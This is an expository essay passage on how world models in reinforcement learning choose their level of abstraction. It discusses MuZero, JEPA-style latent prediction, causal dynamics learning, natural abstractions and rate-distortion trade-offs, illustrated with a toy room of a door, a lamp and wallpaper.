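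MuZero's encoder turns the current observation, such as an image of the Go board, into a hidden state $z^0$. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and a reward. A prediction network estimates a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero chooses a move by using these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones.

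For training, Schrittwieser and colleagues sample a position from recorded play and run the model forward for five steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. Leaving aside some technical details, the loss for a position at time $t$ is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\mathrm{CE}\big(\pi_{t+k},\,\tilde\pi(z_t^k)\big)\Big],$$

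where $z_t^k$ is the hidden state after $k$ imagined steps and $K=5$. Each term compares a prediction with a target:

- The predicted reward $\tilde r$ should match the reward the agent really received.
- The predicted value $v$ should match $V$, the rewards of the next several real steps plus a discounted estimate for the state that followed them.
- The predicted policy $\tilde\pi$ should match $\pi$, the choice of moves that the tree search arrived at. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities.

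This loss does not compare imagined hidden states with real ones or require the model to reconstruct the board or the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition function has no explicit target. According to the original paper, the agent can therefore "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

In the room, this training would still force the hidden state to distinguish (left, open) from (right, shut). Both have a value of 9, but if the recorded action is to cross, a reward follows in only one case, and the model has to predict it. Running the model forward with real actions thus has an effect similar to bisimulation's condition on transitions. The hidden state can drop the lamp and the wallpaper, though the loss doesn't penalize keeping them.

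MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new state of the art on Atari games, which had no written rules for a planner to use. The learned model also reduced the need for new experience. DeepMind (2020) describes a variant that used the model 90% of the time on Atari to work out what it should have done in past episodes.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, gave a theoretical account of why this training works. Ordinary value equivalence requires agreement on single updates of whatever functions are in the set. The proper version requires agreement only on the finished value functions:

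$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_{\pi}=v_{\pi}\ \text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\}.$$

A model that gives every deterministic policy the right value always leads to an optimal plan, but it may still be badly wrong about the environment. Grimm and colleagues sampled such a model for the Four Rooms maze and followed the best policy through it. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the maze doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

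The link to MuZero is an inequality. Using a simplified loss without the policy term, and assuming that errors in the value estimates are reasonably smooth, they proved that for some constant $C$

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\ell_t]\;\ge\;\big\lVert v_{\pi}-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^{K}_{\pi}v_{\pi}\big\rVert^{2}.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for the agent's current policy $\pi$, so pushing MuZero's loss toward zero also pushes this error toward zero.

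The guarantee of an optimal plan covers all deterministic policies, but the inequality covers only the current one, so it doesn't establish how well the model estimates the value of policies unlike the current one. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a loss for them. Across 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount.

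A later analysis found a flaw in the loss when outcomes are random. Suppose the room's door sticks, so that toggling it works half the time, and the current value estimates are 10 with the door open and 9 with it shut. A model that always predicts a single next state can predict one with a value of 9.5, which corresponds to no real state of the room. Its average squared error is 0.25. A model that correctly predicts "open" half the time and "shut" half the time will be wrong on half of all trials, for an average squared error of 0.5, so the loss favors the first model.

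In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that this bias affects every loss in MuZero's family when the model is probabilistic. They correct it by subtracting the variance of the model's own samples, and they recommend learning the value function with a separate, standard loss. They also proved that a model that predicts a single outcome can give correct one-step values even in a random environment. This supports the use of such models in MuZero and in the TD-MPC agents, which use a similar loss for continuous control tasks such as moving simulated limbs. In their experiments, probabilistic models still did better in some environments.

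### A cheetah in front of a video

The practical argument for task-relevant abstraction is strongest in cluttered scenes. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* with the first version of Dreamer, whose training combined image reconstruction with reward prediction. The task was Cheetah Run, in which a simulated cheetah earns reward for running fast. The researchers trained world models at half, equal to and double the original size, both with a plain background and with a visually complex one.

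With the plain background, returns hardly depended on size, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With the complex background, returns were much lower and rose with each increase in size. The cheetah and its reward were the same in both versions, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the background was using up the extra capacity. When driving videos played behind the cheetah, Dreamer reconstructed much of the video but not the animal's outline, which supports this conclusion.

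To repair the problem, the researchers trained two world models side by side. The task model has to predict the reward. The distractor model learns a latent from which the reward is as hard as possible to predict. Each model produces an image, $\hat o^{+}$ for the task model and $\hat o^{-}$ for the distractor model, and a learned mask $M$ blends them pixel by pixel into a reconstruction of the observation:

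$$\hat o = M\odot\hat o^{+}+(1-M)\odot\hat o^{-}.$$

The distractor model would contain no information about the reward if it learned nothing, but this would defeat the design because the task model would have to reconstruct the whole image alone. To prevent this, the researchers also train the distractor model to reconstruct as much of the image as it can by itself. The policy then learns entirely inside the task model.

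The method, Task Informed Abstractions, outperformed Dreamer, DeepMDP and an agent based on the bisimulation metric on cluttered control tasks. In one test, the agent had to move a blue block to a goal among similar blocks. Dreamer's reconstructions often confused a yellow distractor with the blue block, whereas the task model kept only the block and the goal. Fu and colleagues also tested their agent on six Atari games, chosen because existing model-based agents did badly on them. In three of these, it matched or beat strong model-free agents that had trained for twice as long.

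The repair moved the background into a separate network, where it no longer interfered with the policy, without reducing the total amount that the system learned about it. The researchers had to adjust the loss weights for each control task, and an agent trained against random noise did worse when tested against natural video.

### When rewards are rare

All of these methods use the reward to determine what matters, and many tasks provide very little reward. Before the robot in the room earns its first reward, every state it has visited has a reward of 0. A bisimulation computed from that experience therefore puts all of these states in a single class. DeepMDP's losses have the same weakness, because a model whose encoder maps every state to the same latent would predict both the rewards and the next latents perfectly.

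Even frequent rewards can leave out information the agent needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid that is rewarded for moving forward. The motion of its center of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the agent may need to know the position of every limb to choose its next movement. They say that reconstruction captures too much information and reward prediction captures too little.

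The standard reply is to predict values instead of immediate rewards. In the room, the reward separates one class from the other three, whereas the value also shows how many actions away the reward is. A misplaced limb may make the humanoid fall later, so the limb's position affects the value even when it doesn't affect the current reward. Predicting the results of each action separately adds more information, as the two classes with a value of 9 illustrate.

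MuZero's record in board games shows how much a learner can get from rare rewards this way. A game of Go has one informative reward, the result, after perhaps two hundred moves, but MuZero learns by playing against itself, so every finished game supplies a result. In Minecraft, an agent that tries random actions may never find a diamond, and until it does, its value estimates contain no information about diamonds. The reply therefore works well once rewards start to arrive but does little to help a learner find the first one. Values are also a less stable target than images because the learner computes them partly from its own earlier estimates, so errors in those estimates feed back into training.

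This may be why several 2026 papers on cluttered scenes use something other than the reward to identify what matters. *StarWM* (2026) states that relevance depends on the chosen objective, so a method should work with whichever objective the designer supplies. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses a mask that marks the agent's body. Without the mask, its world model reproduced the distracting video and the camera shake with pixel accuracy. With the reconstruction loss applied only inside the mask, the model kept the body sharp and blurred the rest of the image. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses no rewards and plans toward an image of the goal.

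*TaskSense* (2026) stays closer to Dreamer. It selects parts of the image before encoding them and reconstructs only those parts. To guide the selection, it also trains the model to infer each action from the states before and after it. This training signal is available at every step, even without a reward, and the model consistently selected the regions that mattered for control.

Fu and colleagues had warned of a limit to this kind of signal. When a robot arm pushes an object, the arm's motion may be enough to identify the action, so the model can leave out the object. In the room, a model can likewise identify every action from the robot's position and the lamp alone, because if neither has changed, the robot must have toggled the door. The model can therefore leave out the door, which the first task depends on.

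## The case for structure shared across tasks

A model that tracks only the robot's position and the door is no help if the designer later asks the robot to leave the room dark. Supporters of the third position avoid this problem by choosing variables to suit the environment instead of the reward. Doors, lamps and robots affect one another in the same ways even when the designer changes the reward, so a model of those effects should serve many tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It can also learn before it receives any reward, which is difficult for task-specific methods.

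The environment contains far more than any model can hold, so this position still needs a rule for selecting variables. Researchers have proposed keeping what the model can predict, what the agent's actions can affect, or the facts that explain how objects change. A more general argument is that many learners should end up with similar variables, because distant parts of the world affect one another through only a few quantities.

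### Predicting the latent instead of the image

The best-known rule comes from Yann LeCun, whose joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a latent representation of the future instead of the future image (LeCun, 2022). LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, then left to build world models at his own company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, 2026).

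LeCun's example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. One encoder turns this video into a latent, a second encoder does the same for the video of what happens next, and a predictor estimates the second latent from the first. The latents can hold the car's position, direction and speed and omit the trees along the road. Which way the car will turn is as unpredictable as the leaves on those trees, but it matters. LeCun therefore gives the predictor a small extra variable, set to 0 for left and 1 for right, so that it can make one prediction for each turn.

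LeCun argues against predicting pixels because most of the detail in an image is both unpredictable and useless. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the example of each blade of grass in a field. Suppose the leaves outside the room's window flip 1,000 pixels between 0 and 1 at random, while the door handle takes up 20 pixels. The best single guess for a leaf pixel is 0.5, so the leaves add 250 to the squared error however good the model is, whereas getting the handle completely wrong adds only 20. According to the headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a write-up of his talk at a computer vision conference in 2026, LeCun called pixel prediction a false problem.

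Generators such as Dreamer 4 partly avoid this problem because they sample one possible future. Dreamer 4 also predicts latents, as a JEPA does, but its encoder is trained through reconstruction, so those latents still have to represent details like the leaves.

### Why a constant latent would satisfy the loss

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use one of the simplest current forms of latent prediction. Their encoder turns each camera image $o_t$ into a latent of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next latent from the current one and the action. (The predictor also sees a few earlier latents, which the formula omits.)

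$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

On its own, this loss has the same weakness as DeepMDP's losses without rewards. An encoder can bring the error to zero by outputting the same vector for every image, which researchers call collapse. Reconstruction prevents collapse because no decoder can rebuild two different images from the same latent. In a JEPA, the encoder produces the target as well as the input, so training can lower the error by making the target easier to predict.

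One way to prevent collapse is to push the latents of unrelated images apart. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that LeCun's group expects little from these contrastive methods because the number of unrelated examples they need can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Another way is to freeze an encoder that has already learned from other images, but the world model can then use only the information that the encoder keeps.

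V-JEPA 2 learns its own encoder with a different safeguard. Assran and colleagues hide patches of a video and train the model to predict the latents of the hidden patches:

$$\big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta,E_\theta(x))-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the complete video, and $\Delta$ marks the places to fill in. A second encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights $\theta$, produces the target. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, blocks gradients through the target, so each gradient step moves only the prediction. A constant latent would still give a loss of zero, but in practice training doesn't converge to one. Maes and colleagues note that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, since the procedure does not in general minimize any well-defined objective.

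LeWorldModel replaces these devices with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T\big(Zu^{(m)}\big).$$

$Z$ is a batch of latents and each $u^{(m)}$ is a random direction. The program projects the batch onto $M=1{,}024$ directions and uses a statistical test, $T$, to measure how far the distribution of values along each one is from a standard bell curve. If every projection matches that curve, the whole distribution is Gaussian and equally spread in all directions. A constant latent fails the test in every direction, so collapse no longer gives a low loss. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs tuning, compared with six for PLDM, the earlier JEPA that learned directly from pixels.

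The Gaussian shape is also justified when a learner's future tasks are unknown. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced this term, proves that an evenly spread Gaussian latent minimizes the worst error on later tasks. Roughly, if training left almost no variation along one direction, the learner would do worse on a task that depended on that direction. But the proof covers only the shape of the distribution, not which facts about the world the latent should represent.

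### What latent prediction keeps and drops

The prediction term determines what the numbers record. Suppose one of the 192 numbers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If it records which way a leaf is blowing, and the leaf moves at random on every step, the best prediction is 0 and the average squared error is 1. If it records the lamp, the predictor can compute the next value exactly from the current value and the action, so the error is 0. Training therefore favors the lamp over the leaf, even if the leaf covers more pixels.

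The same reasoning favors encoding the wallpaper. It never changes, so nothing in the room is easier to predict, and if the training images include rooms with both colors, encoding the color spreads out the latents without making them harder to predict. Latent prediction removes noise, but it can keep irrelevant details that are predictable. For example, a driving video playing behind a simulated cheetah contains many cars that move smoothly, and a model can predict their motion fairly well from a latent that tracks them.

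Maes and colleagues tested what their latents contained. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position, a linear formula recovered the block's location from the latent with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. The model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments when objects in a video jumped to random places. The rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object abruptly changed color.

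This suggests that the latents represent position more strongly than color, which helps with pushing blocks but would be a handicap in a task where color matters. The researchers also trained a decoder afterward to turn predicted latents back into pictures. The pictures showed the overall layout of a scene but didn't fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper, which a robot may need for grasping. The latent of a single frame may also lack velocity, because one frame doesn't show motion.

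### Planning toward a picture

A JEPA has no reward to maximize, so its user gives it a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the picture into a latent, $z_g$, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final latent comes closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The planner tries many random sequences of $H$ actions, keeps the best ones, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again from a new image.

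This method lets one model serve any goal that a user can photograph, but a photograph may specify more than the user wants. If it shows the door open and the lamp on, the planner will try to turn on the lamp even if the user cares only about the door. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that stating goals in words would often be more natural.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. On Push-T, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it beat DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated arm. Both competitors beat LeWorldModel in Two-Room, the simplest environment, where an agent moves between rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. The room with four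 facts would be an extreme case, because if each of its sixteen states had one image, there would be at most sixteen distinct latents. LeWorldModel's clearest advantage was speed. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in under a second, because it represents each image with about 200 times fewer tokens, the vectors that the predictor processes.

V-JEPA 2 is a much larger system, and Assran and colleagues tested it on real robots. They trained its encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes actions into account, on less than 62 hours of robot video without rewards or success labels. They used V-JEPA 2-AC to control robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a robot policy that imitates demonstrations. Each figure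 is an average over ten trials per lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also planned with a video generator, an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos fine-tuned on the same robot data. In one lab, V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either. The two tied at 20% on grasping the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds even though it evaluated ten times as many candidates per round. This supports LeCun's claim that generating images wastes effort when the purpose is planning. It is weaker evidence about which model represents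 the scene better, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from.

V-JEPA 2-AC also needed help from the researchers, who supplied images of two intermediate stages as well as the goal for pick-and-place tasks, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a larger system with the same design, using a frozen V-JEPA encoder and a bigger predictor. In both systems, training on internet video determines which variables the latent contains before any robot data is used. If the encoder leaves out something a robot needs, a better predictor can't restore it.

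The most recent results come from *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to predict the next latent and propose likely actions. The planner then uses the predictions to choose among the proposals. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with distant goals, and planning was 32 times faster. Because LeWAM learns its proposals from recorded actions, some of this gain may come from better candidate actions rather than a better model of the environment.

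Latent prediction makes failures harder to diagnose. When the robot in the Veo tests reached for a banana instead of a brush, researchers could see the mistake in the generated video. A JEPA produces no video to watch. Liu (2026) calls this problem representational opacity in *Probing the Latent World*.

### Keeping what actions can affect

Predictability alone keeps the wallpaper. A stricter rule, which does drop it, is to keep only the variables that the agent can change and the ones that influence those. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, turned this rule into a learning method. It sorts variables into three groups:

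- Controllable variables are those that the agent's actions affect, directly or through other variables.
- Action-relevant variables are outside the agent's control but influence something controllable.
- Action-irrelevant variables are all the rest, and the model drops them.

In the room, the robot's position, the door and the lamp are controllable and the wallpaper is irrelevant, so eight states remain. The model would also keep a bolt that a timer slides open and shut. The robot can't move the bolt, but the bolt is action-relevant because the door can't open or close while it is shut.

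To discover these relations from data, the method asks whether knowing variable $i$ improves the prediction of variable $j$ when the action and all the other variables are already known:

$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s^{j}_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)}{p(s^{j}_{t+1}\mid a_t,\,s_t\setminus s^{i}_t)}\right].$$

$\mathrm{CMI}$ stands for conditional mutual information, and $s_t\setminus s^i_t$ is the state with variable $i$ removed. Suppose the bolt is shut half the time, at random, and the robot toggles the door. The door's next position is certain given the bolt's state but has a probability of one half without it, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1 bit. If the robot toggles the door on a third of its steps, the average is a third of a bit. For the wallpaper, the two probabilities are always equal, so the result is 0. The method draws an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever the result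 exceeds a threshold.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues proved that this one test per pair is enough to find the true arrows, under assumptions including that the learner observes the full state and that no variable duplicates information in another. The data must also include situations where the effect shows. If the robot never tries the door while the bolt is shut, the estimate for the bolt is 0. The researchers therefore rewarded the robot during data collection for reaching situations where a model using every variable predicted better than one using only the arrows found so far.

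The arrows identify which variables to drop, and they also let the model predict each remaining variable from only the few that affect it. For twenty lamps, each with its own switch, a table that lists every combination of lamp states with every action has about 21 million rows. Twenty separate tables, each covering one lamp and all twenty actions, have 800 rows in total. The separate tables also work for new combinations, because each lamp's next state doesn't depend on the other nineteen lamps.

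The experiments tested this kind of transfer. A simulated tabletop scene contained a robot arm, one cube it could move, two it could not, and three drifting markers that touched nothing. The method identified 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows correctly, which leaves about 54 mistakes. The researchers then moved the markers to positions that never appeared in training. The new model's predictions about everything else stayed about as accurate as before, but those of models that used every variable became much worse. In some of the more complex environments, the accuracy of those models fell by 60% to 90%.

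They also froze the learned model and trained only a reward predictor for each new task, such as lifting the cube or stacking it on another. The causal model needed the least experience, and its policies generalized best to unfamiliar states. A bisimulation learned from one task could not have been reused this freely. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that a robot trained only to open door A may learn an abstraction that omits door B.

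The unfamiliar states differed from the training states only in variables that the method is designed to ignore, so the tests provide little evidence about how it would handle new objects or new physics. The method also starts with a list of named variables, such as the position of each cube. Choosing those variables is much of the work when the input is a camera image, and the researchers left images to future work.

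### Facts about objects and processes that take time

Another approach also learns the named variables, in a form that applies to any number of objects. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents the environment with predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about particular objects, such as "this jug is full". Each predicate is a short Python program that checks the robot's observations, if necessary by querying a model that interprets images. An abstract state is the set of facts that are currently true. A predicate about doors applies to every door, so adding a second door would not require a new predicate.

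Changes in these facts come from causal processes. For example, a jug fills if it is under a faucet and the faucet is on. Both conditions must hold from the start of the process until it finishes, and the jug becomes full after a delay that varies around a typical value. The robot's own actions are processes of the same form. Representing delays lets the robot switch on a burner, chop vegetables while the water heats and come back when it boils. The planner skips from one change in the facts to the next, so it doesn't have to compute the water's temperature at every moment.

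The robot starts with built-in skills such as picking and placing, a few basic predicates and one or two demonstrations. It then alternates between trying to solve training tasks and revising its model. To learn a process, the program collects every stretch of experience that ended in the same change, such as a jug becoming full. A language model proposes several sets of conditions that might explain these stretches, $C$, and the program selects the process $L$ that maximizes

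$$p(C\mid L)\,p(L).$$

The first factor measures how well the process explains the experience, and the second favors short descriptions. "The faucet is on" is short, but it wrongly predicts that a jug on the far side of the room will fill. Adding "and the jug is under the faucet" corrects this. Adding "and the lamp is on" would then make the description longer without improving its predictions, so the program would reject the addition. The program selects predicates in a similar way, adding one at a time as long as the score improves.

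Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated environments. These tasks had more objects and more complex goals than the training tasks. ExoPredicator solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or steering a ball with fans, and more than 80% of those that involved boiling water or growing plants. It needed at most three rounds of practice and learned between one and four outside processes per environment. A reinforcement learning method with 1,000 times as much interaction never reached a high success rate. In four of the five environments, ExoPredicator matched or beat a model that the researchers had written by hand.

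In the plant environment, a plant grows only if the robot waters it from a jug of the same color as its pot. A successful model must therefore include color, which would be unimportant in most of the other environments. In the boiling environment, the program learned that water spills when the faucet is on with nothing underneath, but not that water also spills when the jug underneath is already full.

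The tests support the idea that a small set of facts and processes can serve many tasks within one environment. They don't show that the environment alone determined those facts, because the training tasks influenced what the robot experienced and the language model's proposals drew on what people usually consider worth describing. Liang and colleagues write that the "right abstractions depend on downstream tasks".

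### Why many questions need the same few summaries

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that far-apart parts of a system influence each other only through a few summaries, which he calls natural abstractions. On his account, questions about distant effects tend to need the same information, which is a reason to expect shared variables whatever method a learner uses.

A gas is the clearest example. A one-liter flask of air at room temperature contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would give three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its velocity. Yet we can predict the pressure $P$ on the walls from three numbers for the whole flask:

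$$PV=NkT,$$

where $V$ is the volume, $N$ the number of molecules, $T$ the absolute temperature and $k$ a constant of nature. If the temperature rises by 10%, so does the pressure. Together with the type of gas, the same few quantities tell us how much heat the air holds, how fast sound travels through it and whether a weak flask will burst.

Collisions make the rest of the detail useless for predicting pressure. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, and every collision magnifies tiny differences in position and speed. After a moment, knowing where a molecule started is no practical help in predicting the reading on a pressure gauge across the flask. But collisions don't change the number of molecules or their total energy, so those two quantities still help predict it a minute later.

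We can state the idea more generally. Let $X$ be the detailed condition of one part of a system, $Y$ the condition of a distant part, and $S(X)$ a short summary of $X$. The summary is sufficient for every question about $Y$ if

$$p(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid S(X)).$$

Now suppose the influence of $X$ has to pass through a series of layers, $Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ and so on, each of which depends only on the one before. Information about $X$ can then only stay the same or decrease:

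$$I(X;Y_1)\ge I(X;Y_2)\ge I(X;Y_3)\ge\dots$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Information reaches a distant layer only if every layer in between preserves it. In Wentworth's account, the information that remains is carried by quantities that each layer passes on almost intact, like the energy of the gas.

Wentworth argues that an abstraction is natural only if a large class of questions needs roughly the same information, and that the environment determines whether such a class exists. Without this requirement, the idea would be trivial, because any description is a good abstraction for the questions it can answer. Temperature easily meets the requirement, since many questions about a gas depend on it. It would be useless, as would pressure, to someone who had bet on whether the flask held an odd number of molecules, but almost nothing besides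 that bet depends on whether the number is odd.

If he is right, separately trained models should converge on similar representations. LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proves that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, learn the same representation up to a single rotation whenever each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Rotation preserves distances, so the two representations are equivalent for most purposes. With other kinds of pairs, the representations may not match exactly, but the mismatch is bounded. In the experiments, a text model with 109 million parameters matched the representations of two image models more closely than language models with up to 72 billion parameters did.

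The theorem shows that models converge when their training pairs share the right content, but the people who choose the pairs influence what that content is. For example, two captions of the same photograph will probably both mention the dog and probably not the wallpaper, so a model trained to predict one caption from the other gains little by representing the wallpaper. The gas is also an unusually favorable case, because it settles into a steady condition in which a few quantities describe everything large enough to measure, whereas a kitchen has hundreds of objects that stay wherever someone left them.

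### Relevance without a reward

Critics can object that none of these methods is independent of tasks. Each one replaces the reward with another standard of relevance, such as predictability or controllability, and each standard excludes information that some reasonable tasks need. Latent prediction can discard a number that flashes at random on a display, even if the robot's job is to type it in. Causal dynamics learning discards the wallpaper, so its model can't represent the instruction to switch on the lamp only in rooms with dark walls.

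Wang, Xiao and colleagues accept this point. They give the example of a reward for opening a door when the clock shows 1 p.m., which their abstraction can't represent because the robot doesn't control the clock and the clock doesn't affect the door. They reply that a reward can depend on any variable, so a model that could serve every possible task would have to keep every variable. They assume that tasks involving variables like the clock are fairly uncommon in practice.

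The first half of the reply is right, and it follows from the same counting argument that supports keeping all sixteen states of the room. The assumption is more doubtful, because a household robot will often be told to do things at a certain time, or only if it is raining. But a useful task nearly always requires the agent to change something, so almost every task will involve controllable variables. A standard of relevance can be useful without being neutral if it suits many more tasks than a single reward does, and the lifting and stacking experiments suggest that controllability can do this.

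Causal dynamics learning also lets a model keep a doubtful variable without growing as much. Including the wallpaper doubles the size of a single table for the whole room, but it adds only six rows when each fact has its own table, and the predictions about the door don't change. A designer who suspects that wallpaper might matter one day can therefore include it without making the model much larger, as long as there are few such variables.

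## The case for choosing the level of detail problem by problem

The first three positions each choose one set of variables and use it for every later problem. Supporters of the fourth position prefer to choose a new set for each problem. To leave the room dark, the robot would build a small model of the lamp. If its next job is to carry a box out, it would discard that model and build one of the door and its own position.

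They argue that detail uses resources, so a learner should include it only when it helps enough with the current problem. The learner needs a source of detail from which to build its working model, such as long-term memory or the environment itself. Only the working model has to be small, so a learner could store a detailed model of the kind that the first position recommends and still plan with a few variables at a time.

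### The price of a bit

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the exchange between detail and error exactly. The rate is the number of bits that a description keeps about the state. The distortion is the average loss from relying on the description instead of the state itself. If $X$ is the state, $\hat X$ the description and $d$ the loss, the cheapest code for a tolerated loss $D$ has the rate

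$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\le D} I(X;\hat X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before.

Suppose the robot's model already includes the door, and the designer is deciding whether to add the lamp. The people who use the room nearly always switch the lamp on when they open the door and off when they shut it, so the two match 99% of the time. For a robot that knows the state of the door, storing the lamp as well costs only

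$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.08\text{ bits}.$$

This figure is an average over a long record. In 1,000 moments, the lamp doesn't match the door about ten times, and a record that lists only these exceptions takes about 81 bits. A robot that doesn't store the lamp's state can guess it from the door and will be wrong 1% of the time. If the lamp is on half the time regardless of the door, storing its state takes a full bit per moment, and guessing is wrong 50% of the time.

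Now let each bit cost $L$, let $q$ be the average number of questions about the lamp per moment, and let $c$ be the cost of a wrong answer. In the first case, storing the lamp costs $0.08L$ per moment and guessing costs $0.01qc$, so storing pays when $qc$ exceeds about $8L$. In the second case, storing costs $L$ and guessing costs $0.5qc$, so storing pays when $qc$ exceeds $2L$. The same calculation works for other degrees of matching:

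| Lamp matches door | Bits to store the lamp | Errors from guessing | Storing pays when $qc$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | $2L$ |
| 90% | 0.47 | 10% | $4.7L$ |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1% | $8.1L$ |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.1% | $11.4L$ |

The lamp that takes the fewest bits to store therefore prevents the fewest errors per bit. Over 1,000 moments in the 99% case, storing the lamp takes 81 bits and prevents ten possible errors, or about eight bits per error. When the lamp and door are unrelated, it takes 1,000 bits and prevents 500 errors, or two bits per error. Rare exceptions take more bits each because the record has to include when each one happened.

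The answer depends on the environment through the match between lamp and door, on the learner through $L$, and on the problem through $q$ and $c$. If a question about the lamp comes up once in a thousand moments, storing the 99% lamp pays only when a wrong answer costs more than about $8{,}000L$. That could be true if the lamp sits beside a leaking gas pipe, but it is unlikely if the only concern is the electricity bill. (All of this assumes that the lamp goes on matching the door as often as it did before.)

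The table compares exact storage with no storage, but rate-distortion theory also allows a description that is sometimes wrong. For the unrelated lamp with $qc=L$, the penalty per moment is $0.5L$ for guessing and $L$ for exact storage. A code that gets the lamp right two-thirds of the time needs only 0.08 bits, so its total penalty for storage and errors is about $0.42L$, less than either. The best level of detail can therefore lie anywhere between storing a variable exactly and dropping it.

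### What people leave out of a maze

People seem to choose their level of detail in a similar way when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a construal. They treat a task as a collection of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops you", and a construal $c$ keeps some of these and ignores the rest. The person works out the best plan for the simplified task, $\pi_c$, and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the representation is

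$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the plan's utility in the real task and $|c|$ is the number of relationships kept. Someone who ignores the couch may find a perfectly good way to drag the coffee table across an imaginary living room, but $U$ also counts the stumble over the real couch. The researchers call the choice of the construal with the best balance value-guided construal.

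Their experiments used mazes in which each step carries a penalty of 1, as does each obstacle included in the construal. Suppose one obstacle blocks every direct route to the goal, and the way around it takes 12 steps. A person whose plan ignores the obstacle pushes against it forever, for a total penalty of 100 under the slight discount that the researchers apply to later steps. A plan that includes it has a penalty of about 11 for the steps and 1 for the obstacle. Including a second obstacle, off in a corner, would add 1 to the total without improving the route, so the best construal includes only the first.

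In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The formula predicted these ratings well. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth keeping according to the formula.

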